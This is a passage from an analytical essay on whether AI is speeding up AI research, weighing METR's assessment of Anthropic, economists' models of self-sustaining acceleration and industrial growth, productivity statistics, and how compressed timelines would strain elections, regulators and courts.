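The range across analyses is wider than the statistical interval, and its lower end shows hardly any acceleration. Both Bot Mutiny and Lorica report the lower figure for all developers, and METR offers two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the later rise a correction, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

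The comparison period is also awkward because it includes the arrival of reasoning models. The slower months before they arrived lower the period's average, which makes the later pace look faster, but the one-off jump in scores when they arrived raises the average. It is hard to say which effect is larger without the full data.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos, but that this reading is much harder to defend once recent internal models are included. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5× in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7× in the documentation for a later Haiku model.

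The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster at tasks with clear answers, probably by a factor of 1.4 to 2. All the evidence here concerns such tasks, so it remains open whether the models are also improving faster at research judgement.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, from training larger models, doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks other causes unrelated to AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. It tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

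The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research, and it does not mean that AI has doubled the pace. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 units a year, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the 1.4× figure for all developers gives about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these questions, had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

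Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could not discuss.

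METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on the worry that limited computing power for experiments will slow progress. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders unfortunately can't see how METR reached its conclusion.

The redacted evidence might not settle the question even if Anthropic released it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people with no financial stake in the answer.

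### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks many readers underrate the result. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires AI to speed up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two.

The first step is to separate out training compute, which contributes to progress but which AI assistance does little to increase. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute another factor of ten, so that effective compute grows 50-fold. Twice that pace would be 50-fold every six months, or 2,500-fold a year. Training compute would still supply only a factor of five, so better methods would have to supply a factor of 500. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.7 times their old pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens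 the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and computing doesn't speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of the required factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that labour has to speed up roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Each researcher would then get as much done in a day as they otherwise would in ten, including reading, thinking and meetings. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would speed up progress less, because people who work in parallel duplicate effort.

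Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds encouraging for the estimate. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the inputs are so uncertain that the calculation could have fitted a wide range of large speed-ups. For example, if computing has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill use, the required speed-up is the cube of the factor instead of the square, or between 8 and 27 times before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

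A 500-fold yearly gain from better methods is remarkably large, and part of the rise in scores may come from training aimed at the kinds of task in the index. If so, general research progress has sped up less than the index has, and a smaller contribution from AI would be enough to explain it.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic has published several indicators of how much its own research depends on AI. Tom's Hardware reports the following, all from the company and unaudited:

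- Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase.
- Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- On a recurring test of making training code run faster, the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

The most direct of Anthropic's indicators is the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% to 26%. But this share doesn't measure how much AI contributed to progress. If people did as much work as before and AI added 35 units to every 100 of theirs, AI's share would be 26%. If the added work was experiments that nobody had thought worth running, progress would hardly change.

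Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the figure is still informative. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implies that researchers' output has more than doubled (Kwa 2026). Output rises less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's work. In a simple version of the models, eight times as much code doubles output if coding has a weight of one third, and raises it 2.8-fold if the weight is one half. Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. His assumption seems fragile, since AI systems often write more code than a task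 needs.

Revenue is harder to inflate, but it can also suggest acceleration where there is none. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the combined growth rate even if neither company had sped up.

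### Self-reports and tests that mislead

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them faster.

The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, though the mismatch between belief and measurement may persist. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and more developers, but its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains that the new data give an unreliable signal because many developers no longer want to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who drop out are probably the ones who gain most from AI, which would make the measured benefit too small.

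Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the first one. METR (2026) calls surveys useful but flawed, mainly because respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. For instance, a claim of a fourfold gain could mean that someone writes code four times as fast, or that AI is worth as much as having them do everything four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds the second, stronger claim very unlikely to be true of the AI Anthropic had at the time. Cotra's estimate, made some months later with newer models in use, is more than twice as high. No published experiment resolves the disagreement.

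Automatic tests of coding ability can mislead too. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out how researchers generate and choose ideas. They recommend that companies also track how their researchers spend their time, the number of researchers they employ, and the split of spending between staff and computing. Any one of these could change for reasons unrelated to automation, so they want companies to interpret these measures together.

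### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's assessment of these risks. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report had established it. The staff survey was small, offered coarse answer options and framed its questions badly, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked a possible large acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the supporting evidence was not public.

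By August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident than before, because models had begun to score too close to the top of its most concrete tests for further improvement to show.

A private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in it was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic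 risk from the models of 15 July was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's numbers put the company close to the threshold, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides. The policy also uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, while METR used an average, so the ratio under the policy could be somewhat lower.

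### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

The important threshold for take-off is the point at which AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and other economists, calls this self-sustaining acceleration. Twice the old pace is a sensible point for a company to take stock, but the feedback loop does not change there.

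They prefer this term because people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history. Others mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because fully automated research still slows down if r is below 1. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write for METR (2026) that they care about the question because they want to forecast capabilities, which depends on whether to expect acceleration.

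A company can double its pace and still be well short of this threshold. Suppose AI has made research twice as fast, the company then stops hiring and buying chips, and each doubling of software quality makes further progress twice as hard. To keep the same pace after a doubling, the better software would have to double research output again. If it raises output by only 30%, the pace falls to 65% of what it was, and it keeps falling with each further doubling. AI is helping a great deal, but the company needed growth in staff and chips to sustain its pace.

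Naam estimated that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. METR's later assessment suggests the loop is stronger than many people expected, but it doesn't give a new figure for the shortfall, because the company METR measured was quickly adding computing power throughout.

The next year of data should help to show which explanation is right. If Anthropic's scores keep rising at about twice the old rate, the change since October 2025 would resemble the single shift that Epoch found with reasoning models. If they start rising at three or four times the old rate while computing and staff grow no faster than before, the most likely cause would be a strengthening loop.

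## From more research effort to faster technology and output

If the feedback loop strengthens, AI companies will have far more research effort, and they could put much of it into medicine, energy, materials and other fields outside AI. Those fields might not speed up as much as AI, because they also need laboratories, factories and time. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate the effect with the same growth equation that economists use for the software loop. Here A is the level of technology in the whole economy, which economists measure by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

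### The century-in-a-decade calculation

For the whole economy, Moorhouse and MacAskill set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following Nicholas Bloom and other economists' study of how research has become harder since 1930. With these values, each doubling of researchers eventually raises the level of technology by only 24%. For AI software, the central estimates imply that each doubling of research effort eventually more than doubles the level of technology. The number of researchers has grown about 4% a year, which gives TFP growth of 1.25% a year in the equation. A century at that rate makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive.

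Fitting that century into ten years takes more research effort for two reasons. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work, so a tenfold faster pace requires effort to rise immediately by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. The difficulty of finding new ideas then grows ten times as fast, so effort has to grow 40% a year instead of 4% to hold the new pace. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 29).

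The answer is closer to 1,100. In an ordinary century at 4% a year, the number of researchers rises 50-fold, and a decade that repeats the century at ten times the speed needs the same 50-fold rise, not a 29-fold one. The paper later uses a rounder figure of 1,000. A 21.5-fold jump on the first day is also unrealistic. If research effort grows at a steady rate instead, it has to rise about 2,600-fold to produce a century of progress within the decade.

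The requirement could also be lower. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite evidence that about half of the apparent duplication is actually due to research drawing in less able people as it expanded. Copies of an AI system don't have that problem. With no duplication (a λ of 1), the requirement on the path with an initial jump would fall to about 500-fold.

In their conservative case, research effort rises ten-million-fold (10^7) in the decade after human parity. They calculate that this would make technology about 50 times as productive, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Stepping the equation forward one year at a time gives roughly their result, while solving it exactly gives a 33-fold rise in productivity, equivalent to about 285 years of progress. Both results far exceed the requirement, provided that research needs only thinking.

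### How far physical experiments raise the requirement

To account for physical work, Moorhouse and MacAskill split research effort into thinking (C) and physical inputs such as equipment and manual labour (P), and combine them as C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow, the first jump in thinking has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and later growth has to be 57% a year instead of 40%. To allow for these complications, Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

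The table applies both versions of the equation to a steady rise in thinking over ten years.

| Total rise in thinking | Years of ordinary progress, if only thinking matters | Years of ordinary progress, with physical inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 82 | 47 |
| 10,000-fold | 128 | 73 |
| 100,000-fold | 179 | 104 |
| 10^7 | 285 | 174 |
| 10^10 | 449 | 285 |

The size of the margin depends on which row of Moorhouse and MacAskill's table describes the decade after parity. For their conservative projection, they compare the 10,000-fold requirement with the ten-billion-fold figure in their text, which is a million times larger. The 10^7 in their table is only a thousand times larger. That is still a wide margin, but the 10^7 also depends on the assumption that a 10,000-fold gain in training methods lets a company run 10,000 times as many copies. By the square-root rule in their own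 footnote, it would allow only 100 times as many. Research effort would then rise 100,000-fold, which, with physical inputs fixed, yields almost exactly a century of technological progress.

Assuming that physical inputs stay fixed is pessimistic, since governments and companies would surely build more laboratories if research became so much more productive. But the formula is optimistic in putting no limit on how far extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. If thinking and equipment are strong complements, a fixed stock of equipment caps progress, just as a fixed stock of chips could cap AI research.

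To allow for limits on parallel work, Moorhouse and MacAskill also try an equation in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, an idea they credit to Philip Trammell. A 10^7-fold rise in effort then lifts TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about a 13-fold increase. They concede that this is close enough to tenfold that the case is no longer clear, particularly since the equation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

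The result is weaker than it looks, because progress becomes 13 times as fast only at the end of the rise. If research effort grows steadily through the decade, progress averages about seven times its old pace, which gives about 70 years of progress in ten years. A 100,000-fold rise gives just over 50. The century-in-a-decade claim therefore depends more on whether extra researchers keep speeding up progress than on the size of the projected rise. Economists have no data on research workforces close to this size, so "more likely than not" seems somewhat too confident. A large acceleration that falls short of tenfold seems at least as plausible.

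### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to expect a century of technological progress in a decade despite these limits. If experiments are scarce, AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best ones and analysing the results. They could also reuse old data and run simulations in place of some experiments in biochemistry, materials science and robotics. Human workers, perhaps managed by AI, could move into laboratory work until robots took it over.

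They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields don't set the limit. Even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance, they say, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth.

This argument has two problems. First, a lagging sector can hold back every field that relies on its innovations, a point that *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of predictions about AI, draws from work by Daron Acemoglu and other economists. Better battery designs, for example, are of little use until someone can make the materials. Second, the calculation uses TFP, which weights fields by what they add to the economy's output, so a thousand years of progress in number theory might hardly affect it. People could still reasonably call such a decade a century of intellectual progress, but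 the 600-fold calculation wouldn't describe it.

### Which fields have sped up so far

If AI supplies thinking, the fields that need little else should speed up first. Mathematics is a good example. In 2026, AI helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had put on a list of problems for the century. That year, Liam Price, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, also settled a question that Paul Erdős had left open. Theoretical computer science has seen similar progress. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems.

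A few famous proofs don't show that discovery in general has sped up. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) searched public records for a change in the pace of discovery, using January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the authors warn that mistakes probably remain.

| Kind of discovery | Example | Has the pace changed? |
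|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, which encrypts much internet traffic: 6 in all of 2025, 39 by early August 2026 | Sharply up |
| Mathematics | Combinatorics papers: 377 in January 2026, 743 in July | Probably up |
| Optimisation | Stockfish, a chess program: about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | No clear change |

The first two rows are less impressive than the raw counts suggest. A rise in reported vulnerabilities need not mean a rise in important ones. In the first half of 2026, the number reported rose 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose 10%, although attacks often come much later. The growth in papers may not reflect more knowledge either. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on a large preprint site don't seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than they did before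 late 2022.

Lists of open problems are a better test because mathematicians chose the problems in advance. Of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list, 13 were solved between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, mathematicians and AI systems solved two more and half of a third, or about four a year. Cunningham and Rush call the evidence from such lists weak, and their count ends before the autumn's results. With those results included, it is hard to doubt that mathematics has sped up, though nobody can yet say by how much.

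The optimisation result is the most surprising of the three. It covers seven long-running efforts to make algorithms faster or better, including a contest to train a small language model in the least time. A computer can score this work automatically, and AI usually does well at such work. AI systems have contributed five improvements to the training contest, but these account for only a small share of its total progress. Cunningham and Rush suggest several possible reasons: people have spent much more money on finding vulnerabilities than on optimisation, the remaining optimisation problems may be harder for AI, and AI companies may be keeping their best results secret. If secrecy isn't the explanation, the result is evidence against a strong software feedback loop, which relies on much the same kind of work.

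Their study has no data on laboratory or clinical research, where no single number measures progress. AI has already made parts of that research much faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But a predicted shape leaves out much of what drug developers need to know, and they still have to test the drug in people. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however well it is designed.

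AI could still get more out of each trial. If one candidate drug in ten succeeds, and better design raises that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Each drug would take as long as before to reach patients, so the gains would arrive late in the decade or after it. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that delays of a few years could postpone the start of their fast decade, but they don't think these would prevent it.

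### Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Better technology can raise output much faster if machines also do the building. Today a shortage of workers limits how much output extra machines can add. If AI and capable robots did the workers' jobs, the whole economy could grow as the chip-production loop does, with machines building more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that standard growth models predict super-exponential growth once an economy can build its own labour. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the physical side of this growth an industrial explosion.

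They illustrate the possible speed with a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. A robot can work almost all day and all year, roughly five times a full-time employee's hours, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and wear, it earns $225,000 a year and pays for itself in under six months. If the owners spent all the income on more robots, the number of robots would double about twice a year.

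That figure depends on two assumptions that wouldn't hold for long. The first is that a $100,000 robot can do the job. In 2025 the authors themselves compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots with that of an extremely drunk person. The second is that the going rate for the job stays at $50,000 when millions of robots are available to do it. If competition cut the rate to $10,000, the robot would earn $25,000 a year after costs and take four years to pay for itself. Falling robot prices would offset some of this. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of total production, and at that rate a 100,000-fold increase in the number of robots ever built would cut their price by 97.5%.

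The other example is slower and easier to believe. New power stations and advanced factories take one to three years to build. Suppose automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and owners devote three quarters of them to doing so. The stock then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years and increasing about 16-fold in a decade. Much faster growth seems physically possible, since a population of fruit flies can double its mass in less than a week. But factories need steel, chips, land and planning permission, which are harder to get than the food flies live on.

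Energy and materials would allow many doublings. Capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans would give the world 100 times its present energy supply. The authors estimate that solar plants on that scale would use about 20 billion tons of copper, while geologists put all known and undiscovered resources at under 7 billion. The authors expect miners to turn to poorer ores and engineers to find substitutes. That is plausible, but it adds another condition that must be met within the same few years.

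All of this can happen only once robots are good enough, and people would have to build the first generations. Machines would also have to take over every essential physical job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a theoretical paper on the limits of automation, concludes that human labour remains necessary, even with unlimited computing power, if there is just one essential physical task that machines cannot do.

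### Slow sectors can hold back the whole economy

Computing has already gone through a much larger increase than the one in these projections, with little visible effect on economic growth. The Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Charles Jones's observation that the computing power on a desk today is roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. The American economy grew at about 2% a year throughout.

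Economists explain this with the Baumol effect. Suppose half of an economy's workers make goods and half care for people, and everyone wants the two in equal amounts. The workers making goods then become 100 times as productive, while productivity in care stays the same. Nearly all the workers move into care, and the economy produces only about twice as much of both.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in a 2017 paper. They found that growth could in principle become infinite if AI replaced people in producing both goods and ideas, but that otherwise the tasks that are hardest to improve would hold it back. Tadepalli notes that this is why they make full automation the condition for explosive growth.

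Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software (2% of the economy) | Gain from infinitely productive AI in all cognitive tasks (a third of the economy) |
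|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With their preferred σ of 0.3, automating all cognitive work raises output by about 18%. This estimate assumes that the tasks in the other two thirds of the economy stay as they are, but in the century-in-a-decade argument, AIs doing research improve those tasks by designing better robots, drugs and machines.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts improving as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Ord's objection to infinities applies here too, so the years up to 2040 are the more useful part of the simulation.

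Even permanent bottlenecks leave room for substantial growth. With a σ of 0.3, infinitely productive machines in 95% of tasks would raise output about 3.6-fold, roughly as much as a century of ordinary productivity growth. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Slow sectors are therefore a strong argument against very fast growth continuing indefinitely, but a weaker argument against a decade of it.

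The disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their automation rates on history, and even their fast case extrapolates from computers, which people had to program for each job. The Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The speed of automation also affects the result of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model. Past automation rates are the wrong guide if AI can learn any job, but they remain a good guide for physical work until robots improve. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) adds that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring some dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain.

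### Slow adoption

A technology also has no effect on output until people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption usually takes decades, and that AI will be no exception. In their best-known example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came some 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there have to test it carefully.

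Current evidence on firms supports them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, describes three groups of firms in an interview that Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Some have become less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have seen little benefit yet. Most have not really started. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and have gained a lot. Furman thinks the other groups will follow, and expects productivity growth of about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%. Some people in Silicon Valley hope for 10%.

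People who expect a fast take-off can reasonably argue that adoption could be quick in research, because an AI company can use its own models the day they are ready, and a new laboratory or automated factory has no old layout to rebuild. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a single country which allowed rapid building would soon have most of the world's industry, and that its rivals would feel strong pressure to follow. They also expect AI to help with adoption, for instance by managing the workers who build the first robots.

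The reply is weaker for hospitals, schools, courts and power grids, which can't start again from nothing and serve people who may not want them to change quickly. These sectors make up a large part of modern economies, so technology could advance quickly in new laboratories and factories for years while most people's working lives changed much more slowly.

### What productivity figures show

A century of progress in a decade would mean TFP growth of about 12.5% a year. US TFP rose 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Growth averaged about 1.3% a year from 2021 to 2025, close to the 1.25% that Moorhouse and MacAskill treat as normal.

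Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot. The rate was 0.3% in the first quarter, according to Quartz (2026), and 2.1% in the second, according to Mutikani's *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.4%, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947.

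AI probably explains only a small part of this growth. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. The signs are clearer in the information sector, the industry closest to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

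Ten-year forecasts of AI's effect on TFP are modest too, though they vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite forecasts of less than 0.1 percentage points a year from Acemoglu and 0.7 points from Aghion and Simon Bunel. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both use the same formula and differ only in their inputs. Neither forecast is about AI that can do all of a researcher's work, so even if Acemoglu is right about today's systems, the decade after human parity could look very different.

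The same applies to the productivity figures, since nobody claims that human parity has arrived. They are good evidence that AI can prove famous theorems and write most of a company's code without yet raising national output much. An industrial explosion would have to begin in manufacturing, which shows no sign of one. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American factories produced 0.1% less per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and their productivity has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019.

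## What faster change does to decisions, laws and public bodies

If technology advanced ten times as fast, elections would still come every four years and judges would still need as long to read a case. Moorhouse and MacAskill see this mismatch as the main difficulty of a fast decade. When only technology speeds up, people have to make each decision in less time or accept that more will change while they make it. This problem wouldn't arise if everything sped up equally, because the same events would just happen sooner.

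If technology advanced ten times faster, the effect would be much like people thinking and acting ten times more slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine the last century with all the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. With a hundredfold speed-up, people would be awake for ten minutes a day.

### A century of history in ten years

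They also imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a single year. The table shows four other stretches of history compressed in the same way, and adds a column for hundredfold compression.

| Event | Actual length | At tenfold | At a hundredfold |
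|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| Start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima | 3 years | under 4 months | 11 days |
| Hiroshima to the Cuban missile crisis | 17 years | 21 months | 2 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours | 3 hours |

If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. At a hundred times the speed, Kennedy would have had about two minutes and Arkhipov about five.

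Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis. He later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". That is believable because many of the president's advisers favoured air strikes at first, and the group argued for six days before he announced a blockade. If events moved ten times faster, those six days would shrink to about 15 hours. If they moved a hundred times faster, the group would have about an hour and a half.

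The example exaggerates, because a crisis doesn't automatically shorten in proportion to the pace of research. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days partly because Soviet ships had to cross the Atlantic and messages between the two governments took hours to arrive. Faster research would not have sped up the ships. Technology does sometimes shorten a deadline directly, as when ballistic missiles, which arrive in about half an hour, replaced bombers that took many hours.

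The third row of the table probably describes the more realistic worry. Governments had 17 years after Hiroshima to think about nuclear weapons before the Cuban missile crisis, and they still came close to disaster. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow only afterwards. At ten times the pace, they would have had less than two years to prepare, even if the crisis had still lasted 13 days.

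### How much changes while a procedure runs

Most public procedures have a fixed length, so a useful measure of faster change is how much changes while they run. In the table below, "a year of ordinary change" means a year of technological progress at the recent pace.

| Procedure | Length | Ordinary change at tenfold | Ordinary change at a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice of a US drug advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
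| EU AI Act, from proposal to its first rules applying | 3 years 9 months | 38 years | 380 years |
| A US president's term | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the original date for most of its rules | 5 years 3 months | 53 years | 530 years |

At tenfold, a president would leave office in a world as different from that of the inauguration as 2025 was from 1985.

The EU's AI Act shows that long procedures cause problems even at today's pace of change. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and the original timetable set August 2026 for most of the rest. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models of that kind, so negotiators had to add them before the law was adopted. If ChatGPT had appeared a year after adoption, the EU would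 have needed to amend the law.

The hundredfold column is less realistic for the longer procedures. The largest rise in research effort in the previous section's table gives about 450 years of ordinary progress over a decade, and a four-year presidential term at a hundredfold pace would take up 400 of those years. A short burst is easier to imagine. Three months at that pace would bring 25 years of ordinary change before most legislatures had finished a first round of hearings.

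These figures are also averages, and public bodies deal with particular fields. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that AI might invent hundreds or thousands of excellent drugs that would still need human trials and official approval. The drug regulator would then face a growing queue of candidates for trials, rather than five months' worth of new medicines in each notice period, and would have to decide which to let through first.

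### What stops working first

A government can choose to shorten some delays, such as a required 15 days' notice of a meeting. Other delays exist because information takes time to arrive or people take time to learn, and those are much harder to cut.

Learning by trial and error requires waiting for results, so it would probably fail early as change speeds up. Suppose a country regulates a new product, collects two years of data on the effects, and takes another year to amend the rule. Over 30 years of ordinary change, it can correct the rule ten times. At ten times the pace, the same change takes three years, so the country can correct the rule once. At a hundred times the pace, it takes less than four months. The country can't correct the rule at all in that time, and the data it has begun to collect may describe a product that people no longer use.

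Courts decide new cases by comparing them with old ones, which works when the old ones are similar enough. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line outside someone's home was not a search under the Constitution, and it reversed that view in 1967. Judges had 39 years of other cases, and of living with telephones, before they settled on a better rule. If change came ten times faster, they would have less than four years, about as long as one contested case can take to reach the court.

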